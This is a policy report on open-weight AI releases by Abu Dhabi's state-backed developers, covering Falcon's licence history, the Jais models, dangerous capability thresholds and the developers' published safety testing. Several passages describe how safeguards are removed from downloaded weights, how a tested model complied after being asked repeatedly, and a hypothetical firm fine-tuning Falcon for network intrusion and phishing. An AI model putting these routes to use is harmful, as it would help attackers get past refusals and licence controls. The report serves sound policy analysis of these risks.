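# Open-Weight Releases by Gulf State-Backed AI Developers and the Prospect of Dangerous Capabilities

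## Open weights, dangerous capabilities and Abu Dhabi's three developers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Three institutions in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates, have published such models since 2023: the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the company G42. Their model lines are Falcon, K2 and Jais. The emirate's government or ruling family backs all three institutions. Publishing a model that can give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is a security problem because nobody can take the model back.

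### What weights are, and how developers share them

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. Training adjusts billions of them at a time until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. The largest model in MBZUAI's K2 Horizon release of September 2026 has 375 billion weights. Training is the expensive part, costing hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. Anyone who has the finished file needs only enough computing hardware to run the model.

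Many developers share a model without releasing its weights. The levels of access in the table, and all the examples except K2 Horizon, come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review with guidance from more than 100 experts.

| Level of access | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer runs the model | Flamingo (Google) |
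| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software and build products on the answers | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further for a particular need, through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model, run it on any suitable machine and modify it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
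| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer built the model, within the licence's limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Do all of this without restrictions on use | K2 Horizon (MBZUAI) |

When users can reach a model only through an app or an API, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, suspend accounts and fix faults for everyone at once. The developer loses these controls over any copy of the weights that someone downloads.

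Most developers of downloadable models release less than the common label "open source" implies. A fully open release includes the training data or the recipes for it, the code, and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) lists all of these among the published materials. They matter a great deal for transparency because they let outsiders retrace how the model was made, but the weights alone are enough for misuse.

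Licences are a separate question from access. Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, allows any use, including commercial use. Some developers instead attach an acceptable use policy, which forbids certain uses and binds whoever accepts the licence. Such terms may not achieve much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it. A licence gives a developer grounds to sue users who break its terms, but the developer often cannot identify them once they have downloaded the model.

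### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't reverse the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk management. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced the framework jointly. Because release is irreversible, the order of steps matters. The developer of GLM-5.3 gave access first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and API customers, and released the full weights only after safety evaluations were complete, so it could still have stopped at any stage before the last.

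Once the weights are public, copies spread. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates deletion as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Deletion does little to stop a determined person, who can find a copy on another site or on a private disk. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

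The developer also cannot see who runs the model or for what, so it cannot detect patterns of abuse or ban accounts. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can train those refusals away. Most users don't need to do this themselves, because one skilled team can supply everyone else. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report thousands of model versions on Hugging Face from which someone has deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025.

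The largest models, however, need substantial hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is slightly at odds with their own point that a skilled group can give ordinary users a model stripped of its safeguards, though those users would still need hardware powerful enough to run it.

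A more promising defence is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can recover knowledge that a model never acquired. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such filtering can resist hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training. The model may also lose some useful abilities, and Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies.

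Model weights published in Abu Dhabi are available in every other country the same day. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the management of open-weight misuse as "a shared international interest".

For most models, it hardly matters that a release cannot be reversed. Open weights let researchers inspect a model directly, let hospitals or ministries keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let people adapt a model to languages that the large companies neglect. These benefits may well outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, but it is difficult to tell when a model has become that capable.

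### When a capability counts as dangerous

Several large developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. These usually take the form of if-then commitments, which require the developer to have stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a dangerous capability threshold.

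OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets three capability tiers for cyberattack. A model reaches the second if it substantially helps small organisations scale up their operations, such as by automating an entire attack against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if, equipped with tools, it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives a novice (someone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole production cycle itself through connected equipment.

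Other developers use nearly the same biological threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the published frameworks and found slight variations on one test: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline. Debates about open weights more often concern marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, and that baseline rises with every new model. When OpenAI was deciding whether to publish gpt-oss, its staff retrained the model for malicious tasks and assessed the result against both baselines. The retrained versions stayed below the company's high capability thresholds, and OpenAI judged them not substantially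 more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for the second comparison keeps shifting. They have a point, because many releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can together add a large amount. The argument for using marginal risk anyway is that withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally capable one.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences for an open-weight developer. OpenAI can deploy a model that has reached a higher tier if its safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough, and many of those safeguards work after launch, such as automated detection, human review and investigations. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these post-launch safeguards. Tse and colleagues conclude that thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, and that testers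 should judge a model by the most harmful version a capable outsider could make of it. In their scheme, a model with moderate risks gets a staged or restricted release, and one that crosses a red line is not released until it has been evaluated again.

The best public measurement of how close open-weight models are to these levels on cyberattack comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks that tested particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The simulated network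 had no active defenders, so these results are weak evidence about attacks on well-guarded targets. But safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks but complied after being asked again a few times.

The lag matters because two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. A lag of four to seven months would put open-weight models at that level between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict this, and it tested only cyber capabilities, so the results do not extend to biology. Still, a developer that routinely releases the weights of near-frontier models should expect to face the question of whether to release one with dangerous capabilities soon, if it has not already.

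### The three developers

TII makes the Falcon models. It is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), and Najwa Aaraj is TII's chief executive, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’*. The Government of Abu Dhabi established ATRC, which sets the emirate's priorities in advanced technology. In its profile for the STS forum, an international science conference, ATRC says that "capability is sovereignty".

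MBZUAI is a university devoted to artificial intelligence and named after the president of the UAE. In May 2025 MBZUAI (2025) launched its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which builds the K2 models and has laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Sunnyvale, California, so that part of the organisation sits on American soil. (The Chinese company Moonshot has used the label K2 for one of its Kimi models, which have no connection with MBZUAI's.)

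G42 is an artificial intelligence and cloud computing company. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, according to Channel Post MEA's *G42’s Inception Partners With Kore.ai*. Two of its subsidiaries, Inception and Core42, recur in the history of the Jais models. In October 2023, Cabral (2023) reported in *Gitex* that G42 had merged Inception, then its research and development arm, with two other units to form Core42. But Inception continued to operate as a company under its own name. A later list of G42's businesses, published by the Formula 1 team Mercedes-AMG F1, describes Inception as the "AI models factory" and Core42 as the provider of cloud and high-performance computing.

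Inception has been called Inception42 since mid-2026. Campaign Middle East's *G42’s Inception rebrands to Inception42* describes a rebranding of the existing company, which now presents itself less as a research institute than as a supplier of "sovereign agentic AI", software that carries out tasks for governments and large firms under local control. The company still builds models. In July 2026 it launched Siraj, an Arabic model for government and business use developed with Microsoft, according to Al-Ittihad's *«إنسبشن 42» تُطلق «سراج» للارتقاء بنماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي العربية* (2026).

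The institutions also overlap. MBZUAI launched Jais 3 in October 2026 through the IFM and in collaboration with Inception42, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026). A decision about the weights of a Jais model may therefore involve both a university and a company.

Abu Dhabi provides the main cases because three of its institutions have built models and published the weights over several years. Saudi Arabia and Qatar also have state-backed models, including Qatar's Fanar and Saudi Arabia's humain-m3. TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026) reported that HUMAIN, a Saudi state company, commissioned humain-m3 from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

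Those releases came when the stakes were fairly low. Would TII, MBZUAI and G42 keep publishing weights if one of their models crossed a dangerous capability threshold? If they intended to, who could stop them: the authorities in Abu Dhabi, the United States, the European Union, or the sites that host the files?

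## Falcon and its changing licences

Between May 2023 and December 2024, TII used six licences for its Falcon models. The first required royalties, and TII replaced it with Apache 2.0 within a week. The next four all forbade certain uses. These changes matter because the licence is TII's only control, though a weak one, over a model once people have downloaded it.

### From royalties to Apache 2.0 and back

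Abu Dhabi announced Falcon 40B, a language model with 40 billion weights, on 25 May 2023. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) reported that researchers and businesses could use it. Faisal Al Bannai, the secretary general of ATRC, gave this reason for the release: "We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI."

The licence that TII (2023) attached to Falcon's weights was less generous than the announcement. Anyone who expected to earn revenue from Falcon had to apply for permission in writing. Unless TII set another rate, the user then owed 10% of annual Falcon revenue above $1 million, so a firm with $3 million would have paid $200,000. The licence treated any model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative of Falcon, so a firm could not avoid the royalty by training a second model. It had no acceptable use policy or other rules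 about conduct.

TII dropped the royalties after six days, moving Falcon 40B to Apache 2.0 on 31 May. In its announcement, *UAE’s Falcon 40B, World’s Top-Ranked AI Model from Technology Innovation Institute*, TII said it was responding to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and that open access strengthened the UAE's position as a leader in the field. Apache 2.0 grants are irrevocable, so people can still use Falcon 40B on those terms whatever TII decides about later models.

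TII switched from Apache 2.0 to its own licence for its next flagship, Falcon 180B, released in September 2023. The new licence was based on the Apache text but added an acceptable use policy and a limit on "hosting use", which meant offering other people shared access to the model through an API, either to get answers from it or to fine-tune it. Any company that wanted to do this needed a separate licence from TII.

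The hosting limit was narrower than it sounds. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a company could build and sell applications on Falcon 180B, run the model on its own or rented machines, and use it internally. A cloud provider could also rent out computing power to a customer who ran a private copy. It just couldn't sell access to a copy that many customers shared. (The drafting was a little careless: the clause that obliges redistributors to pass on the hosting limits points to the section on trademarks.)

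This was a commercial restriction. It would have been an odd safety measure, because the licence restricted shared services but not private copies, where abuse is harder to catch.

In *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user called it disappointing that TII had gone back to restrictive licensing after a successful open-source launch, and asked whether the Apache terms should carry over if the new model built on the old one. Another replied that they would not, because Apache 2.0 lets people release derived works under different terms and TII owned the model in any case. Using a permissive licence for one model likewise does not commit any other developer to using one for the next.

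### The later releases

TII dropped the hosting limit in May 2024 with Falcon 2, a model of 11 billion weights, but kept the acceptable use policy. The licence for Falcon Mamba 7B that August has almost the same wording as Falcon 2's, according to the texts collected in TII's *Terms and Conditions* (2024). In December 2024 TII stopped writing a new licence for each model and introduced the TII Falcon License with Falcon 3. This licence covers any model to which TII attaches the required copyright notice. The Falcon 3 models have 1 billion to 10 billion weights, according to their description on Hugging Face.

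TII released Falcon-H1 under the same licence in May 2025, in sizes from 500 million to 34 billion parameters. In the same week, TII launched its first Arabic model, Falcon Arabic. Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* reported that people could not download Falcon Arabic and that TII might later release it under a special licence.

TII released two more models, Falcon H1R 7B and Falcon-H1 Arabic, on 5 January 2026. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) reported that Falcon H1R 7B, which is built for step-by-step reasoning, was released on Hugging Face under the TII Falcon License. The press release for Falcon-H1 Arabic, carried by CXO Insight ME, directed readers to TII's chat website. TII's technical post on Falcon-H1 Arabic lists three sizes, the largest with 34 billion weights, and invites readers to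 try the models, but does not name a licence.

| Date | Release | Largest size (weights) | Licence | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 40B | 40 billion | TII Falcon LLM License | Permission and royalties for commercial use |
| 31 May 2023 | Falcon 40B, relicensed | 40 billion | Apache 2.0 | None on use |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | 180 billion | Falcon 180B TII License | Acceptable use policy; separate licence for shared hosting |
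| May 2024 | Falcon 2 | 11 billion | Falcon 2 11B TII License | Acceptable use policy |
| August 2024 | Falcon Mamba | 7 billion | Falcon Mamba 7B TII License | Acceptable use policy |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | 10 billion | TII Falcon License | Acceptable use policy |
| May 2025 | Falcon Arabic | 7 billion | None announced | No download at launch |
| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | 34 billion | TII Falcon License | Acceptable use policy |
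| January 2026 | Falcon H1R | 7 billion | TII Falcon License | Acceptable use policy |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1 Arabic | 34 billion | None named at launch | Launch offered access through TII's chat site |
| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati, Falcon-ASR, Falcon OCR Arabic | 7 billion | None named at launch | Launch offered Falcon-Emirati through Falcon Chat |

The three October 2026 models are specialised. Falcon-Emirati handles the Emirati dialect, Falcon-ASR, which has 1.6 billion weights, turns speech into text, and the third extracts Arabic text from images and documents. It is unclear whether any of them is open-weight. According to the launch announcement in Al Bayan, *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), Falcon-Emirati is available through the Falcon Chat platform. The announcement mentions neither a download nor a licence for any of the three.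 Falcon-Emirati's weights may still be public, since Alsuwaidi (2026) introduced the model in *Falcon-Emirati* on Hugging Face, where TII posts its downloadable models. Until TII confirms a download, Falcon-Emirati is better counted as a hosted model.

TII's leaders have also changed their emphasis. In 2023 they talked about sharing with the world, but in the October 2026 announcement Al Bannai said that having these capabilities inside the UAE gives the country real freedom to develop them and set its own priorities. A government can have that freedom without publishing any weights.

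### How the acceptable use policy works

Every downloadable Falcon model since September 2023 has come with an acceptable use policy. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 2 bans four things:

- breaking any applicable law, whether local, national or international;
- exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, or trying to;
- generating or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others;
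- defaming, disparaging or harassing others.

TII used the same four bans for Falcon 3. None of them mentions weapons or cyberattacks by name, though using Falcon to build a biological weapon would clearly breach the first two, and most hacking would breach the first. Users can also train away a model's refusals and publish the result without breaking any of the bans, unless their purpose is itself forbidden.

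The policy binds any person or organisation that uses the rights granted by the licence, and they must make sure that their employees and contractors comply. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must include the use restrictions as enforceable terms in the agreement with the next recipient and provide a copy of the licence. Users also may not turn the model's output into other works for a forbidden purpose.

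TII can change the policy at any time. The licence defines it as the latest version on TII's website and tells users to keep checking that page. If TII added an explicit ban on weapons research tomorrow, the ban would apply to people who downloaded Falcon 180B three years ago. This makes the policy more adaptable than the licence, which TII cannot revoke, but it also creates a risk for businesses, because a use that complies today might be banned next year. However, a court could well refuse to enforce a sudden and unreasonable change.

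The Falcon licence is vague about the consequences of a breach. No clause ends a user's licence for misuse, and the only termination clause deals with patents. Under that clause, a user who sues someone over patents in the model loses the patent rights that came with it. TII's best argument would be that it grants the copyright licence "subject to" its terms, so anyone who breaks those terms is copying the model without permission. TII could then sue for infringement or for breach of contract. However, many countries have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, and the licence does not say which country's law applies.

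A firm could download Falcon-H1-34B, train it further on intrusion code and phishing messages, and sell the result to clients who break into company networks. The download would be lawful. The training alone would be too, because a firm that sold the same model to companies for testing their own defences would comply with every term of the licence. The intended use breaches the licence, and TII cannot see that use from outside.

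When it sells the product, the firm is supposed to give its clients the licence, write the use restrictions into their contracts and state publicly that it built the product with TII's technology. A firm in this line of business would do none of that, so its clients would have a copy without a licence and would not have agreed to any terms. TII would probably learn of the product only if a victim, a researcher or the police traced it back to Falcon. If TII managed to identify the firm, find a court with jurisdiction and win, it could get damages and an order to stop, but the clients' copies would still work.

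The same firm would have had a harder time with TII's Falcon app. The app's November 2025 terms forbid users to upload malware or try to bypass safety systems, and they let TII suspend an account without notice. Disputes go to the UAE's courts. TII can enforce these rules because the model runs on its own servers. With the downloadable models, it can only threaten to sue, which is unlikely to deter a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

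When Reuters asked about privacy in 2023, Al Bannai presented it as an advantage that TII has no access to the data users put into Falcon, because they run it on their own systems. For the same reason, TII cannot see when users misuse the model.

The policy still has some use, because companies with lawyers and reputations tend to follow licences, and they often supply the model to everyone else. NVIDIA's page for trying *falcon3-7b-instruct* online, for example, links to the TII Falcon License and carries the required credit to TII. An acceptable use policy can discourage a reputable company from selling a harmful product, but it is unlikely to deter people who would use a model to make a biological weapon, since they are already prepared to break much more serious laws.

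### Is Falcon open source?

TII and the newspapers covering it regularly call Falcon open source. The term is accurate for Falcon 40B's Apache 2.0 licence, but critics say it is wrong for every later release, because the usual definition requires an open-source licence to let anyone use the work for any purpose.

Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), an opinion piece by Alek Tarkowski, makes this case most fully. Tarkowski compares Falcon 180B with Meta's Llama 2, which he considers a prime example of "openwashing", or claiming credit for open source while keeping restrictions that it does not allow. He argues that both of TII's additions break the standard but should be judged separately. The rules on conduct are at least an attempt to balance sharing against risk, and some supporters of open source accept them. He finds the hosting limit more troubling.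 TII had trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud service, which was also offering the model to customers, so the limit may have protected Amazon from competitors. Tarkowski admits that there is no public information about the partnership, so this part of his argument is a guess.

TII seems never to have answered the objection directly, though it chose its words with some care in 2023. In the introductory note to the first licence, it warned readers that the licence differed from other "open source" licences, and by September it was calling Falcon 180B an "open access" model. Tarkowski thought that term made things worse, since open access normally refers to academic publishing. In 2024 TII dropped the hosting limit, the restriction he had criticised most, but it gave no sign that he or anyone else had persuaded it.

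Later descriptions were less careful. In May 2025, Aletihad reported that all Falcon models were open source and available on Hugging Face, although TII launched Falcon Arabic that week without offering it for download. In January 2026, the newspaper described Falcon H1R 7B as open source under the TII Falcon License, whose acceptable use policy still applied.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Falcon* entry assesses Falcon-H1-34B and classes its licence as "not an open license". The weights are available, but the index found no training code and only a small sample of the main dataset that TII has described for the Falcon series. On that evidence, Falcon-H1 is open-weight but not fully open.

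Whether a Falcon model is called open source has some practical importance, partly because European Union law treats open-source models more leniently. It matters much less for misuse, because an attacker needs the weights, and TII published them for both Falcon 40B and Falcon-H1. The stricter licence gives TII somewhat better grounds to object to misuse after it happens.

### Smaller models since 2023

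Falcon 180B is still the largest model whose weights TII has published. The open-weight models TII has released since then have at most 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many, and several are far smaller.

TII presents the small size of its models as a choice. When it launched Falcon-H1, Al Bannai said that leadership in AI was "not about scale for the sake of scale" but about making tools that everyone can use. Hakim Hacid, the chief researcher at TII's AI centre, told Alzaabi for *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) that TII had deliberately put efficiency ahead of scale with Falcon H1R 7B to make advanced reasoning practical for more people. He gave accessibility and collaboration as the reasons for releasing it openly. Neither man said that TII had kept its models small for safety. Cost may well have played a part, since larger models need more computing power to train,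 but TII does not give that as a reason.

Small size does not guarantee that a model is safe. According to Aletihad, Falcon H1R 7B scored 88.1% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, ahead of a rival with twice as many weights. It did so partly because it reasons at length before it answers. A limit based on size alone would not account for that kind of improvement.

Small models are also much easier to run. Developers usually store each weight in two bytes, so Falcon 180B takes up about 360 gigabytes and needs several expensive processors. In February 2026 TII published a compressed version of Falcon H1R 7B that uses one byte per weight, or about 7 gigabytes in total, and fits on a good home graphics card. Compression lowered the model's score on a newer edition of the same competition by less than one percentage point. Hardware costs don't limit who can misuse a model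 this small, as they do with the largest open-weight models.

The present Falcon models are fairly harmless because they are not very capable by current standards. TII compared Falcon H1R with other open models of up to 47 billion weights, not with the leading closed systems. Small models also tend to store fewer facts, which probably limits their usefulness in biology more than in mathematics. So TII has not yet had to decide whether to publish a model near a dangerous capability threshold. It has been comfortable releasing small models since 2023, but that record is little evidence of what it would do with a powerful one.

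### What TII has published on safety testing

TII publishes detailed results on how well its models perform but very little on how dangerous they might be. For example, its post introducing Falcon-H1 Arabic reports scores for Arabic language understanding, science, dialects and cultural knowledge at all three model sizes. The section on responsible AI is one short paragraph, in which TII warns that the models may repeat biases from their training data and produce false information. TII advises users not to rely on the models alone for medical, legal or financial decisions, and recommends that they run their own evaluations and add "appropriate guardrails" before using a model for sensitive purposes.

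The post does not report any test of whether the models could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. It explains how TII trained them to follow instructions, handle long documents and hold a conversation, but does not describe any training to refuse harmful requests. It also does not report any attempt to retrain a model for malicious purposes, which OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

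The launch of Falcon H1R 7B was similar. Aletihad said the accompanying technical report covered training strategies and performance on reasoning benchmarks. The model's 68.6% score on a coding test was a selling point. Cyberattacks involve writing code, but a general coding score does not show whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a defended system.

For a 7-billion-weight model the missing tests may not matter much, and TII could have run some without publishing them. Still, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, TII had promised, along with other developers, to assess its frontier models for severe risks. The Falcon licences, however, supply each model "as is" and make the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute. A hospital choosing a chatbot can reasonably make that decision for itself, but leaving it to individual users is much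 less reasonable when the danger is to other people and only TII can test a model before the weights are public.

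## Jais and the release of Arabic models

Jais is a family of Arabic and English language models that G42's subsidiary Inception develops with MBZUAI. The American chipmaker Cerebras was a third partner up to Jais 2. The partners published the weights of each of those generations under Apache 2.0, so Jais users have had fewer rules to follow than Falcon users. Jais 3 followed in October 2026, and its language models appear to be open-weight too, though their licence is unconfirmed.

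### From Jais 13B to Jais 2

The first Jais, released in August 2023, had 13 billion weights. In its model card, *jais 13b*, Inception, MBZUAI and Cerebras promised "a full open source license" and invited commercial use. They trained it on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that G42 and Cerebras had unveiled a few weeks earlier, according to MBZUAI's *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model*. Because Cerebras, the hardware partner, is American, the United States may have some influence over how the Jais models are trained.

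Later in 2023, G42 released Jais 30B with the weights and the code needed to run it. A third version came out in early 2024. Core42's *jais-30b-v3* page on Hugging Face lists its licence as Apache 2.0.

In August 2024 the Jais range grew to 20 models, with between 590 million and 70 billion weights each. The National (2024) reported that one of them was small enough to run on a laptop. The *Jais Family Model Card* divides the models into those the partners trained from scratch and those they adapted from Meta's Llama 2. The 70B model, the largest Jais of 2024, was an adaptation and so depended on an American company's model.

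Jais 2 ended that dependence in December 2025. The partners trained both versions from scratch, one with 8 billion weights and the other with 70 billion. According to their technical report, *Jais 2* (2025), they used Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, each of which links 64 Cerebras machines. The training text was about 2.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training the larger model took just under 10^24 operations.

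MBZUAI (2025) correctly called Jais 2 "open-weight". Outsiders can run and modify the model, but they could not repeat its training from the technical report. Although the report describes the training in detail, it does not name the English web collections that the team compared, labeling them Corpus 1, 2 and 3.

| Date | Release | Sizes (weights) | Training hardware | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
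| August 2023 | Jais 13B | 13 billion | Condor Galaxy 1 | Apache 2.0 |
| November 2023 | Jais 30B | 30 billion | Condor Galaxy 1 | Apache 2.0 |
| Early 2024 | Jais 30B v3 | 30 billion | Condor Galaxy 1 | Apache 2.0 |
| August 2024 | Jais family | 590 million to 70 billion | Condor Galaxy | Apache 2.0; Meta's terms also apply to models adapted from Llama 2 |
| December 2025 | Jais 2 | 8 billion and 70 billion | Condor Galaxy 1 and 2 | Apache 2.0 |
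| October 2026 | Jais 3 | 900 million to 375 billion | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; developers describe the language models as open |

### Why an Arabic model needs English and code

The partners' main technical problem was a shortage of Arabic text. Larger models need more training text, and the Jais 2 team ran its data experiments at 20 tokens per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights needs 1.4 trillion tokens, but the team had 624 billion in Arabic.

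The first Jais team had addressed the same problem by mixing 116 billion Arabic tokens with 279 billion English ones. MBZUAI said the English text would help through "cross-language transfer". A model stores what it learns from both languages in the same weights, so facts and patterns of reasoning from English text can improve its answers in Arabic. Developers add code partly for the same reason, since it contains long chains of precise steps.

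To test how much Arabic Jais 2 needed in its training mixture, the team compared a mixture that was 20% Arabic with one that was 8% Arabic and had more mathematics and code. Trial models with 6.7 billion weights averaged 43.8% on Arabic tests with the first mixture and 43.3% with the second, and the team chose the first. The small gap suggests that much of a model's ability in Arabic comes from material in other languages, although the experiment does not isolate the effect of Arabic because the shares of other material changed too.

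The Jais team also kept more of its Arabic text. The filters for the first Jais rejected documents with even a little noise, such as leftover web code. The new filters clean those documents and discard only those that are mostly noise. For fine-tuning, the team translated English examples into Arabic where it had too few original Arabic ones.

Jais 2 did well in Arabic. Inception42's *Jais 2 8B Chat* reports that the 8B model scored 58.6% on AraGen, which grades written answers for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.8%, and an earlier Jais model with 6.7 billion weights scored 41.0%. Inception helped create AraGen, so a result on someone else's test would be more convincing. Jais 2 did less well in English. It followed all the instructions in 63% of the prompts on a standard test, compared with 75% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

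Jais 2 is a general-purpose model as well as an Arabic one. Mathematics made up 20% of its main training mixture and code another 10%, and people can use it entirely in English. If a future Jais model could plan a cyberattack, its focus on Arabic would not make it any safer. Jais 2 probably added little risk of this kind, because people could already download models that were at least as capable in English.

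### What is known about Jais 3

Jais 3 is a much larger release. Emarat Al Youm describes six "open" language models with 900 million to 375 billion weights, plus a speech model. Jais Voice, the speech model, transcribes formal Arabic and the dialects of 19 countries, and lets users give the language models spoken instructions. The IFM and Inception42 say their small and mid-sized models beat the open models they compared them with.

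The developers built all of these on K2 Horizon, the fully open release that MBZUAI (2026) launched in September. K2 Horizon also has six models in the same size range, so each Jais 3 language model is probably an Arabic version of one of them.

A closed or API-only release would have been a change of practice, and is unlikely for the six language models because the newspaper calls them "open", a word it does not use for Jais Voice. As the history of Falcon shows, that word does not establish the licence terms. K2 Horizon's licence, Apache 2.0, does not determine the terms of Jais 3 either. It requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the legal notices and mark the changed files, but the developers could still have attached an acceptable use policy to Jais 3 or withheld a model.

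Withholding Jais 3 would have prevented little misuse. Anyone with enough hardware could already download K2 Horizon, the model underlying Jais 3, and train it further on Arabic text. Jais 3 mainly adds better Arabic, including the dialects, and training on office tasks such as preparing documents and presentations. Fluent dialect could make fraudulent messages more convincing, adding modestly to the risk. If K2 Horizon had been dangerous, MBZUAI would have had to withhold it in September, because a safety review of Jais 3 in October would have come too late.

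### What the Jais team tested for safety

The Jais 2 team published much more about safety than TII has for its recent Falcon models. It trained the models on about 116,000 questions and safe answers, some on general harms and some on sensitive subjects in the Arab world. It then tested them on three Arabic-language benchmarks.

The most detailed of these, the Arabic LLM Safeguard Evaluation, has about 5,800 prompts. About 2,700 cover general risks such as misinformation, discrimination and malicious use. Native Arabic speakers wrote the other 3,100 about regional matters such as governance, repression and disputed history. Each answer to these regional prompts is scored from both a governmental and an oppositional perspective. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the responses. The team also ran the test with a safety prompt, an instruction placed before each question that tells the model to refuse help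 with explosives, toxic agents, weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

| Model | Safety prompt | Safe answers: general | Safe answers: regional, governmental | Safe answers: regional, oppositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | No | 80.8% | 90.2% | 95.0% |
| Jais 2 8B | Yes | 84.5% | 93.8% | 98.4% |
| Jais 2 70B | No | 82.8% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Jais 2 70B | Yes | 88.0% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

The safety prompt worked very well on regional politics but much less well on general harms, where the larger model gave unsafe answers 12% of the time. Without the prompt, that model gave 469 unsafe answers to the general questions. Of those, 268 concerned malicious use if the risk types in the report's chart, which are numbered but not named, follow the order in the text.

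For an open-weight model, the rows without the prompt are more relevant, because anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the prompt out. Even those rows overstate the model's safety, since a malicious user can also train away the refusals. Aletihad (2026) quoted Preslav Nakov, the MBZUAI professor who helped lead the Jais 2 project, as saying that "one safety mechanism is never enough". He described layers of protection running from data preparation to system prompts and user interactions. That is sensible advice for the Jais chat app, but the protections in system prompts and user interactions do not come with the weights.

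"Safe" also has a partly political meaning here. For regional disputes, one of the judge's questions was whether the response would "confirm the country's narrative" and affirm its sovereign rights and historical claims. An accurate answer could fail that test. The team also found that the original scoring had marked many harmless answers as unsafe, so it changed another question to count balanced answers, as well as refusals, as safe. This correction seems reasonable, but the scores are therefore not comparable with earlier ones on the same benchmark.

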